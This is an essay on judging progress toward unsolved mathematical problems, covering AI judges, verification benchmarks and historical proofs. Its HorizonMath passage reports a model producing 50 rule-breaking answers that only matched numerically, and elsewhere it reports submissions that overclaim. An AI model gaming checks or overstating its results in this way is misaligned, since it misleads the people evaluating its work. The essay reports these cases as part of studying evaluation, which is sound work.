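Mathematicians sometimes judge a claim they can't check by its consequences. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a score called Consequence-Based Utility. A language model reads the problem and one candidate solution, then tries closely related questions with known answers. The candidate's utility is the model's average success rate on those questions.

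One of their problems is to find a number attached to D₈, one of a family of symmetry groups called Coxeter groups. The right method is to count certain classes of group elements, called left cells. One wrong candidate sets out to count left cells but then assumes that there are as many of them as irreducible representations, which are a different kind of object. A neighbouring problem is to find the same number for another group, E₇. A model given a correct candidate can reuse its method for E₇, but a model that copies the wrong candidate's mistake will get E₇ wrong too. In Setlur and colleagues' terms, the model is a prover, and utility is the prover's value on a different problem.

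Son and colleagues tested the score on 70 problems written by mathematics faculty, with up to two neighbouring questions each. Every problem had one expert solution and nine solutions by language models, four correct and five wrong. For comparison, the same models rated each solution directly from 1 to 10. Both methods used 64 runs. In the table, AUC is again the chance of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one, as a percentage.

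| Model | AUC, direct rating | AUC, utility | Top choice correct, direct rating (%) | Top choice correct, utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 76.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.0 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.8 | 76.2 | 61.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5 | 71.4 | 62.6 | 73.4 |

Direct rating did worst on the experts' own solutions, which were often terse. When GPT-OSS-120B rated solutions directly, it scored the expert solution above the average wrong one on 49 percent of problems, compared with 83 percent when it used utility.

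Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had rated above average but that had below-average utility. About 71 percent left out steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 69 percent contained invalid reasoning. Because they picked only wrong solutions that had low utility, the sample can't show what utility misses. Utility does miss some correct solutions, since with Qwen3-235B only 52 percent of the correct model-written solutions had above-average utility, while direct rating put 90 percent of them above average.

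The difficulty of the neighbouring questions matters in the same way as the strength of a prover, because the model will get very easy questions right and very hard ones wrong whatever it has read. On a set of contest problems, which are easier than the experts' problems, GPT-OSS-20B had an AUC of 64.0 with utility and 69.1 with direct rating.

Son and colleagues use utility, a measure of an attempt's usefulness, as evidence that the attempt is correct, whereas someone judging progress cares about the usefulness itself. An attempt with the right method but an arithmetic slip in the last line could have high utility. That would be the right verdict on progress, but it would count as an error in their study. The definition of utility doesn't require a finished solution, but they tested only complete ones.

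Neighbouring questions are also harder to write for open problems. The faculty knew the solutions, so they could write questions that depend on the same key lemma, but nobody knows the key lemma of an unsolved problem. Any neighbouring question with a known answer can also be solved with existing methods, so a new idea might not help with it. Son and colleagues tried generating neighbouring questions automatically, from related papers or with Gemini 3 Pro, and utility still beat direct rating. But a language model decided which solutions in that test were correct, and the neighbouring questions still needed answers. Son and colleagues leave truly open problems to future work.

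### Estimates learned from past proofs

Someone who has read many proofs may be able to guess when a new one is nearly finished. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to predict how many steps remain in a Lean proof. Each step applies a tactic, a command that closes the current goal or replaces it with other goals.

To make the training data, the researchers ran an existing prover, ReProver, on theorems from two large collections. They kept the shortest proof it found for each theorem and labelled every position in that proof with the number of steps left. Most of the proofs took only one or two steps, so the researchers discarded 99 percent of the short ones and kept every proof with more than 20 steps.

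On test theorems, the model predicted the exact number of remaining steps 75.8 percent of the time, and its average error was 3.15 steps, so when it was wrong, it was off by about 13 steps on average. Without the earlier steps of the proof, its accuracy fell to 62.5 percent. The shortest way to finish a proof depends only on the goals that remain, so a model that measured distance to a proof should not need the earlier steps. George and colleagues suggest that these steps show which strategy the proof is following. The model therefore seems to be partly predicting what ReProver will do next, and another solver might need more or fewer steps.

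The predictions helped ReProver search for proofs. The search normally continues from the unfinished proof whose tactics have the highest probability under the prover. George and colleagues gave that probability a weight of 80 percent and the predicted number of steps 20 percent, which raised the share of theorems proved within the time limit from 41.4 to 45.2 percent. When the search used only the predicted number of steps, the share was 18.5 percent.

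The training data may explain this collapse. Every position in it came from a successful proof, so it contained no dead ends. If the current goal is false, no number of steps will prove it, but the model still predicts a number. The tactic probabilities presumably steered the combined search away from many false goals. The Prefix Utility Model's training data included both failed and successful attempts, but only on problems with known answers.

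All the reported tests use theorems from the same two collections as the training data. The improved search proved more theorems than ReProver alone, so the predictions have some value for theorems slightly beyond those ReProver could already prove. This is weak evidence that they would help with an open problem, which may need a much longer proof or a method that appears in neither collection.

A program can also count the goals that remain, which requires no past proofs. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) compares rewards of this kind with rewards for validity. Training a prover to prefer valid tactics made more of its tactics valid, but the prover proved slightly fewer theorems. Rewarding it for the number of subgoals it solved, with a different training method, led to more proofs in up to 20 percent less time. The count can mislead,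 because it rises when a solver safely splits "A and B" into two goals and stays the same when a solver unsafely replaces "A or B" with A.

### Language models as judges of partial results

One can also ask a language model how far an attempt has progressed. In RefGrader, a model without a reference solution did this badly, even on olympiad problems with known solutions. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OpenProblemBench* on 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics for which they had found no published solution.

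Seven AI systems worked on each problem for up to 12 hours. Four language models then judged every submission independently, without a reference solution. A judge could call a problem solved, partly solved or unsolved, and graded partial results as follows:

- trivial: a direct application of standard results, or an easy special case
- nontrivial: a result for a meaningful family of cases, a better bound, or a reduction that removes part of the difficulty
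- breakthrough: a result that overcomes a central obstacle and substantially changes the remaining work

The judges differed greatly. The table shows their verdicts on the same 82 submissions from one system, GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Judge | Unsolved | Trivial | Nontrivial | Breakthrough | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 7 | 67 | 7 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 28 | 49 | 2 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1 | 39 | 35 | 3 | 4 |
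| Qwen3.8-Max | 8 | 36 | 33 | 1 | 4 |

GPT-5.6-Sol rated 74 of the partial results nontrivial or better, and Qwen3.8-Max rated only 34 that highly. With solved problems included, the totals are 75 and 38, so the two judges disagreed on at least 37 of the 82 problems about whether the submission got beyond trivial progress. By this count, GLM-5.3-Flash ranked second among the seven systems according to GPT-5.6-Sol and sixth according to both GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. All four judges ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash last.

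Part of the difference may come from how readily each judge accepted a submission's claims, since a judge that accepts an unproved statement will also credit the progress that proving it would represent. Li and colleagues also recorded overclaiming, where a submission asserts more than its argument supports. GPT-5.6-Sol found it in 25 of GLM-5.3-Flash's submissions, while the other judges found it in 60 to 76.

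The judges disagreed about complete solutions too. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted 22 submissions from the two OpenAI systems, one of which was GPT-5.6-Sol itself, and only 8 from the other five systems combined. Each of the other judges accepted 14 to 19 from OpenAI's systems and 22 to 26 from the rest. GPT-5.6-Sol may favour arguments written in its own style, or it may have found real errors that the other judges missed. No experts checked the verdicts, so we can't tell which explanation is right. On ten problems, all four judges accepted the same submission. On another eight, at least one judge accepted a submission, but none was accepted by all four.

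Even when the judges agree, they could all be making the same mistake. In one submission, Kimi-K3 checked its calculation against a brute-force program and got matching results, but both used the same wrong convention. Only a separate identity exposed the error. Li and colleagues warn that the judges may share errors in the same way, and call for independent expert review.

A result can also be correct and substantial without being new. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-Max web access, the number of its partial results that GLM-5.3 rated nontrivial or better rose from 59 to 68, but the number of problems it solved stayed at five. The model may have used the literature better, or it may have repeated known results that GLM-5.3, still judging offline, didn't recognise. These were single runs, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

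Model judges did much better in a smaller study that compared their scores with people's. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI agent that researches conjectures and can revise the statement it is trying to prove as it learns more. The study compared the agent with two simpler methods on six open problems in optimisation, the study of how to find the best value of a function. GPT-6 Astra and human reviewers separately scored the 18 final submissions from 0 to 7. Their scores matched on 13 and differed by one point on the other five.

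One of the problems concerns BFGS, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function. The task is to find the slowest rate at which BFGS can converge, expressed as a number called the order, and to determine whether any run is that slow. One submission proved that the order is always at least 1 but did not show that some run has order exactly 1, and the model and the humans both gave it 4. PACE constructed such a run, which solves the whole problem, and both gave it 7.

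Scores like these measure how much of the requested result an attempt has established, but they contain little information about how hard the rest is. In the BFGS problem, a reviewer could give the lower bound 4 points without knowing how long the missing construction would take to find.

The good agreement may be partly due to the scoring scheme, which was specific to each problem. Six problems from one field are also a small sample. In a further test on one of them, Miao and colleagues disabled or replaced parts of PACE in five ways. The model gave the resulting submissions 3, 6, 6, 5 and 3 points, and the humans gave them 3, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The model never gave a lower score than the humans, and its scores were 1.2 points higher on average.

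PACE's work on that problem also shows how a lemma can gain value later. The agent needed a limit on the curvature of the function it was minimising. It rejected its first proposed limit after finding an allowed function whose curvature grows exponentially. A weaker limit held, but only near a minimum, and PACE hadn't yet shown that the algorithm would stay there. PACE kept the weaker limit and later proved that the algorithm's path stays within a suitable region, which made the limit usable. A judge could have confirmed the weaker limit's validity as soon as it appeared, but its contribution to the proof depended on a result PACE hadn't yet proved.

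### Records and constructions

Some open problems come with a quantity that a program can measure. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems. Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration. Programs check three kinds of answer: formulas for numbers known only approximately, improvements on a published record, and objects that nobody has constructed.

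One of the record problems is to fill seven rows with six whole numbers each, making the largest number as small as possible. Every row starts at 0 and increases, and no difference between two numbers in the same row may occur twice anywhere in the array. The best published value is 112. Each row has 15 differences, so the array has 105. These are all different positive whole numbers, so the largest difference must be at least 105, and so must the largest number. The best possible value is therefore between 105 and 112.

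An array whose largest number is 111 would be an indisputable improvement. It would also narrow the range of possible answers, which most partial results can't do. But it wouldn't show how hard the next improvement is, or whether 111 is already the best possible value. The best array might look nothing like the new one, so the new one might not help anyone find it. A series of records also doesn't show where the records will stop, as the bounds on matrix multiplication illustrate.

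A near miss is even weaker evidence of progress when the solution is a formula. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches the known value to 20 decimal places, or to every reliable place if there are fewer than 20. The fraction 355/113 matches π to six decimal places, but π is irrational, so searching for better fractions will never produce an exact formula. The number of matching digits is therefore useless as a measure of progress until there are too many to be a coincidence.

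Even a close numerical match doesn't prove that a formula is correct, so Wang and colleagues generally treat matching formulas as strong conjectures until someone proves them. One problem is to find an exact formula for an integral whose value is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found one that matches to 140 digits, and their paper also gives a derivation.

A model can also match the digits without finding a formula, for example by writing code that evaluates the integral numerically. HorizonMath forbids this, and a language model checks for violations. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's Codex software, produced 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules. Without the check, the system would have appeared to solve far more problems than it did.

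Models found new results for six of the 103 unsolved problems, and experts confirmed them. Two improved published records, and four were formulas.

Construction problems usually have no useful scale. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of symbols exactly once. One HorizonMath problem is to find three such squares, each orthogonal to the other two. A program could count the missing pairs, and a solver could try to reduce that number, but three squares that are only a few pairs short may be impossible to repair, and there may be no solution. HorizonMath scores these problems as pass or fail.

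FrontierMath: Open Problems works in a similar way and had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that each problem has its own checking program, which its makers test on variants of the problem with known solutions. Often the program can confirm only one of two possible answers. For instance, it can check a proposed example of an object, but not a claim that no such object exists, so proofs of impossibility have to go through ordinary mathematical review.

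The checking programs can misjudge solutions. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the organisation removed two problems because the programs wouldn't have recognised correct solutions reliably enough, and another because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check exists. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath both depend on hand-written checking code and include only problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find.

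How much progress a new record represents also depends on who tried to beat the old one and how hard they tried. Epoch AI counts a record problem as solved as soon as an AI beats the existing record, and then retires the problem. Mathematicians may have worked hard on the old record, but nobody has yet tried to beat the new one, so a second improvement might be numerically larger but much easier to find.

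### Special cases and reductions

A judge can use proved partial results to estimate progress without a numerical scale. If an attempt settles some of the cases, the judge can check the proof and list exactly which cases remain. But the judge can't tell from this list whether the same method will work on them.

The theorem about primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 is a special case of Dirichlet's theorem, which says that if a and b have no common factor greater than 1, then infinitely many primes leave remainder a on division by b. The trick with N = 4P − 1 also works for remainder 5 on division by 6, using N = 6P − 1, but it fails for remainder 1 on division by 4. If 5 is the only prime on the list, then N = 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both 3 and 7 leave remainder 3. A product of two such primes always leaves remainder 1, so N needn't have any prime factor that leaves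 remainder 1. Dirichlet proved the general theorem in 1837 with quite different methods, from analysis. Someone who had measured progress by counting settled cases would have seen steady progress with a method that couldn't prove the general theorem.

Something similar happened on an OpenProblemBench problem about networks in which every point has the same even number of connections, d. Linus Pauling proposed a formula that estimates how many ways there are to put an arrow on each connection so that every point has equally many arrows in and out. The problem is to show that a suitably scaled error in the estimate shrinks to zero as d grows, however many points the network has. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks whose size is tied to d. GPT-6 Astra also tried methods that covered only special cases, but it noted why they couldn't go further and switched to one that split the calculation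 into a small exceptional part and a remainder it could control. This gave a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size, and all four judges accepted the proof.

A reduction from problem A to problem B shows that any proof of B would also settle A, and one can check the reduction without solving either problem. As with any stronger goal, though, B may turn out to be false, or harder to settle than A.

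A judge can sometimes learn how hard an unproved statement is by looking at what else would follow from it. Suppose a solver says that its theorem follows from a certain lemma, and the lemma would also settle a famous conjecture. The lemma is then at least as hard as the conjecture, apart from the work of deriving the conjecture from it. If strong mathematicians have failed to prove the conjecture for decades, the solver is unlikely to prove the lemma in its next few steps. The judge can use this evidence without a solution to the original problem, but needs to know the surrounding field.

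Work on P versus NP shows that reductions can achieve a lot without indicating how near a proof is. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Researchers have connected this kind of problem by reductions to tens of thousands of others, such as colouring a map with three colours, so a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all. Each reduction is a correct theorem, and together they explain why the question matters so much. They also make P ≠ NP easier to attack in one respect, because proving that just one of these problems has no fast method would be enough, though nobody has done this for any of them.

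### Proofs that a method can't work

Researchers have also proved that certain methods can't settle whether P equals NP. These results, known as barriers, let a judge rule out a whole class of attempts before anyone has a solution.

The relativization barrier concerns arguments that treat programs as black boxes. Many arguments about what programs can do remain valid when every program has access to the same oracle, a device that instantly answers questions of one fixed kind, whatever that kind is. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in 1975 that P equals NP with one oracle but not with another, so an argument that works with every oracle can't prove either answer. This limit applies to the simplest use of diagonalization, a technique that defines a problem so that every program on a list gets at least one case of it wrong.

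The natural proofs barrier, discovered by Razborov and Rudich in the 1990s, concerns circuits of logic gates. To prove P ≠ NP, it would be enough to show that some problem in NP needs very large circuits. A natural proof does this by finding a property with three features:

- A program can quickly test for it, given a complete table of a function's values.
- A substantial share of all functions have it.
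- No function with small circuits has it.

The proof then shows that the NP problem has the property. But a quick test for such a property could also distinguish truly random tables from ones that small circuits generate to look random. Cryptographers believe that no fast program can make this distinction for the best generators. If they are right, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs very large circuits. The relativization barrier does not depend on such an assumption.

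A judge can use a barrier to assess both correctness and progress. If an attempted proof of P ≠ NP would work just as well with every oracle, it must contain a mistake, even if the judge can't find it. If a solver is committed to such a method, none of its steps can make progress, because the solver's chance of success is zero throughout.

Proving a barrier can count as progress by Setlur and colleagues' definition because it can raise the chance of finding a proof, even though the barrier theorem is not part of that proof. Suppose a solver has ten attempts and divides them equally among five methods, only one of which can work. Each attempt with that method has a 10 percent chance of success. The solver tries the right method twice, so the chance of solving the problem is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If a barrier rules out three of the other methods, the solver can try the right one five times,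 and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

But a method that avoids every known barrier may still fail for some other reason. Recent work on a related question illustrates this. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the determinant is easy to compute, while the permanent appears to be very hard. The question is whether the permanent is hard for circuits that only add and multiply, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes as the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that the permanent is hard for these circuits.

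Anthropic's theorem gives a lower bound of about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3) operations for such a circuit on an n × n matrix. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but very slowly. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, it overtakes n¹⁰ only when n is larger than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so even on this question there is a vast gap between the lower bound and the best known method.

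Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered this result a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Both proofs end with a diagonalization, which he expected lets them avoid the natural proofs barrier, but he couldn't yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier. The result raised his confidence that P ≠ NP is true from 95 to 96 percent, but he wrote that nobody could say whether a proof would take a day or a year. Nine days later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that there were no good approaches to the problem and that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

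## What have later solutions shown about earlier judgements of progress?

Nobody can check forecasts like Aaronson's and Fortnow's until someone settles P versus NP. But for the many other famous problems that mathematicians have solved, one can compare what people thought of a step at the time with what it later contributed. In the cases below, researchers found out whether a step was correct long before anyone could tell how useful it was, and they were often wrong about its promise.

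### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with as few countries as possible. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If that country shrinks to a point, the remaining map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough. Kempe then had to restore the country and find a colour for it.

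Suppose it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. The red neighbour belongs to a chain made up of all the red and green countries that connect to it through other red and green ones. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it forms a ring with the restored country and cuts off the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side then frees blue.

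This part of the proof is correct. The mistake is in the case of five neighbours, where Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap is safe alone, but the first can break the ring that made the second safe, and then no colour becomes free. Heawood drew a map on which this happens. That map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem. Heawood also showed that with five colours a single swap always works, so Kempe's method proves that five colours are enough for every map.

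Kempe couldn't repair the proof, but later mathematicians kept his plan. They looked for a list of arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one, and tried to show that none can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Kempe's proof had failed only for the entry on his list in which a country has five neighbours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced that entry with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements, which they checked by computer using colour swaps along Kempe's chains. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list to 633 arrangements in 1997, again using Kempe's chains.

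In 1890, a careful reader could have identified exactly which case of Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem failed. It was only one of a short list of cases, but no one settled it until 1976, with the help of a computer.

### The gap in Wiles's proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that any counterexample would give an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a type of cubic equation) that is not "modular", meaning that it doesn't correspond to a certain kind of highly symmetric function. This reduced the theorem to the conjecture that a large class of elliptic curves is modular. Ribet later recalled that he, like most mathematicians, had thought this conjecture completely out of reach, but Andrew Wiles started work on it at once.

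Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. That summer Nick Katz, one of the referees, asked about a step that turned out to have a gap. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of an object called a Selmer group, and Wiles's construction didn't provide one. In December Wiles announced that his reduction of the problem to this limit was correct, but that the calculation of the limit was incomplete. He expected to finish it soon with the ideas from his lectures.

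Andrew Wiles was right about which parts of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were valid, but the ideas he was relying on didn't close the gap. He worked on it for months with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, while examining why the construction failed, he saw how to use it to complete a different approach that he had given up about three years earlier. The repaired proof appeared in 1995.

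Wiles's final argument doesn't use the flawed construction, although studying why it failed led him to the repair. He knew the problem best, yet he had judged the approach that worked to be a dead end. He closed the gap in about a year, but from the outside his error had looked like Kempe's, since each left most of a long argument intact and one part unproved.

### Records for matrix multiplication

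The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can achieve, ignoring arbitrarily small margins in the exponent. The product has n² entries, so ω is at least 2. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) describes ω = 2 as the common conjecture.

Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices shows that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most about 2.81. Every later record was also a correct theorem giving an upper bound on ω. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 2.25. The table shows how far each bound was from the expected answer and from the true one.

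| Bound | Value | Distance from 2 | Distance from 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 0.807 | 0.557 |
| Strassen, 1987 | 2.479 | 0.479 | 0.229 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 0.376 | 0.126 |
| Le Gall, 2014 | 2.373 | 0.373 | 0.123 |
| Last record before OpenAI's, 2026 | 2.371 | 0.371 | 0.121 |

The last of these records had covered 84 percent of the way down from 3 to the actual answer, though anyone who expected the answer to be 2 would have said 63 percent. The November proof changed the measure of how much progress the records had made, but they all remained valid.

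The records had also nearly stopped improving, falling by a total of about 0.004 after 1990. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, suggests that they stalled near 2.37 because the true value of ω isn't 2. This can be only part of the reason, because the records were still 0.12 above 9/4, and OpenAI's new methods closed that gap within weeks. The company reported a bound of 2.258 in late September 2026 and released the proof that ω is at most 9/4 on 2 October.

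The older method had limits of its own. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2024) notes that every bound since 1986 had come from this method, known as the laser method. It starts with a calculation that is known to take few steps and that contains several small matrix products with variables in common. It takes a high power of this calculation, then sets some variables to zero so that the remaining products share none. An inequality proved by Arnold Schönhage turns these separate products into a bound on ω. Every record from 1990 onwards started with a calculation found by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd.

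Ambainis and colleagues proved that the exact form of analysis used in this approach up to 2014 could never reach 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants could never reach 2.3078. Later researchers changed the analysis and got slightly below 2.3725, but stayed well above 2.3078.

In 2014 the theorem left open that the variants could lower Le Gall's record by up to 0.065. This was up to 53 percent of the remaining distance with ω at 9/4, but would have been at most 17 percent if ω had been 2. The theorem was correct in either case, but nobody could tell from it how much of the remaining distance the method might cover.

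Before the new results, *Matrix Multiplication*, a page from an online list of open problems, listed two alternative targets: any bound below the record of 2.371339, or a proof that some new technique escapes the 2014 limits. OpenAI's three preprints illustrate the difference between these targets. Li (2026) reports in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that the first preprint improved the record only slightly, through a complicated laser-method analysis. The second contained the new technique, and the third used it to reach 9/4.

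### A false shortcut

Li explains the technique through a tempting but false argument. Suppose we want the q sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀, for i from 1 to q. Calculating them directly takes 2q multiplications. But for any number λ other than zero,

(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ

Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ gives the sum we want plus an error, λxᵢyᵢ, which shrinks to zero with λ. Since x₀y₀ is the same for every i, we need only q + 1 multiplications. (Approximate methods of this kind are good enough for bounding ω.)

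The sums look just like the entries of a 1 × 2 matrix times a 2 × q matrix, which have the form acᵢ + bdᵢ. If the trick worked for that product, it would give

ω ≤ 3 log(q + 1) / log(2q)

which is less than 2.322 for q = 3. But fast methods apply the same scheme to matrices whose entries are themselves matrices, and then the order of multiplication matters. With a = x₀, b = y₀, cᵢ = yᵢ and dᵢ = xᵢ, the trick produces acᵢ + dᵢb instead of acᵢ + bdᵢ. The matrix product is known to need 2q multiplications even approximately, so for q = 3 it takes six and not four.

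Coppersmith and Winograd described this obstacle in 1990. Li presents the later development of the laser method as a long struggle against it, during which nobody knew whether it could be removed completely.

The OpenAI preprints show that this is possible if the calculation is repeated enough times. A high power of the calculation contains very many pieces that share their outputs but have incompatible orders. Combining this power with an auxiliary calculation, the multiplication of truncated polynomials, allows the pieces to be rearranged into one large, genuine matrix product. The rearrangement wastes a factor of two, but this factor is the same for every power, so its effect on the exponent disappears as the power grows.

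The bound of 2.322 is therefore correct, and better than any the laser method had produced. A checker would still be right to reject the original shortcut, because its claim about a single small product is false. But that verdict did not show that a corresponding claim is true for high powers, or that this second claim would break a record that had improved only slightly in decades.

### What the new algorithm took from the old method

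OpenAI's algorithm reuses part of the laser method, but to reach 9/4 it replaces the starting calculation used to set the records. It starts by multiplying two polynomials. If they have a and b coefficients, multiplying every pair of coefficients takes ab multiplications, but interpolation needs only a + b − 1.

Li proves the key step with an asymmetric version of Strassen's 1987 method, in which the surviving pieces may still share one set of variables. The auxiliary polynomial calculation puts the argument outside the class covered by the 2014 theorem, so it can get below 2.3078. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) emphasises that the new construction keeps all the pieces with a fixed overhead, whereas the usual laser method discards most of them.

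*What the Machine Invented* also lists a tool from Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans among the ingredients of the final algorithm. The tool came from a different approach to matrix multiplication that they had developed, based on group theory. Their approach had never set a record, since every record after 1986 came from the laser method, so someone who measured progress by records would have given it no credit.

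Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the upper bound from the complex numbers to every field. They also proved that no combination of the same ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. In October this result resembled the 2014 theorem, since it limited one kind of argument and left open whether another could do better. Li pointed out that there was no known barrier to proving ω = 2 with the family of polynomial calculations as a whole.

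OpenAI's lower bound in November showed that no method can do better than 9/4. The 2014 limit of 2.3078 was 0.058 above the true exponent, while the October limit was equal to it. Neither barrier theorem could show how close its limit was to the true exponent.

Before November, lower bounds had made no progress as measured by the exponent. As Maier explains, the best ones required a constant times n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², and a constant factor doesn't affect the exponent. The new proof is by contradiction. If a method had an exponent below 9/4, it could be used to compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, and repeated compression would make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows. Lean has checked the value of the exponent for calculations that use addition, subtraction and multiplication.

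*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the argument about lists also settles a question in circuit complexity open since the 1970s. Two outside mathematicians noticed this only after publication. A judge who looked only for progress on matrix multiplication, where the theorem was an intermediate step, would have missed much of its value.

### The Riemann hypothesis

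The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI, in 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

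- **The statement:** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
- **The code:** Dozens of people compiled the files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The match:** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The proof:** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

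Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming set theory is consistent. The checkers read an inert export, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out an unproved claim having been added as an extra axiom.

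Checking the proof took about a day, whereas Heawood found Kempe's mistake only after eleven years. A computer has confirmed that every step is valid, but understanding the proof will take longer. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians are only starting to work out which steps contain the main ideas.

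The proof builds in part on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). André Weil had already proved that version in 1940–41, and Stepanov's contribution was a more elementary proof. His method constructs a function with a repeated zero at every solution of an equation, which limits how many solutions there can be. Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because one can't differentiate a whole number. The new proof uses long chains of "theta lifts" as a substitute. Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another.

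The method of Stepanov's proof became a model for the solution more than fifty years later, although anyone counting new theorems in 1969 would have seen little progress in the proof, and none on the original hypothesis.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into a hard estimate about sums over primes and a deduction of the hypothesis from that estimate. Proof checkers have also verified the deduction separately, assuming the estimate. A judge who had only the deduction would have been sure of the reduction but not of how much work remained, much like someone reading Wiles's announcement of December 1993. Earlier reductions gave little reason for optimism. For example, Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about sums of divisors, but nobody managed to prove the inequality directly.

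On 6 October, shortly before the full proof, OpenAI announced a major partial result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line with real part 1, but they need not all have real part 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one combined familiar concepts in a surprising way. It's not clear how much this result helped with the full proof.

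Even leading experts misjudged how close the full solution was. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* recounts that Terence Tao said in October 2026 that the problem was beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released the proof five weeks later. Tao's forecast depended on future solvers' abilities as well as on the mathematics, and the solvers improved faster than he expected.

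### Why these cases don't give a rate

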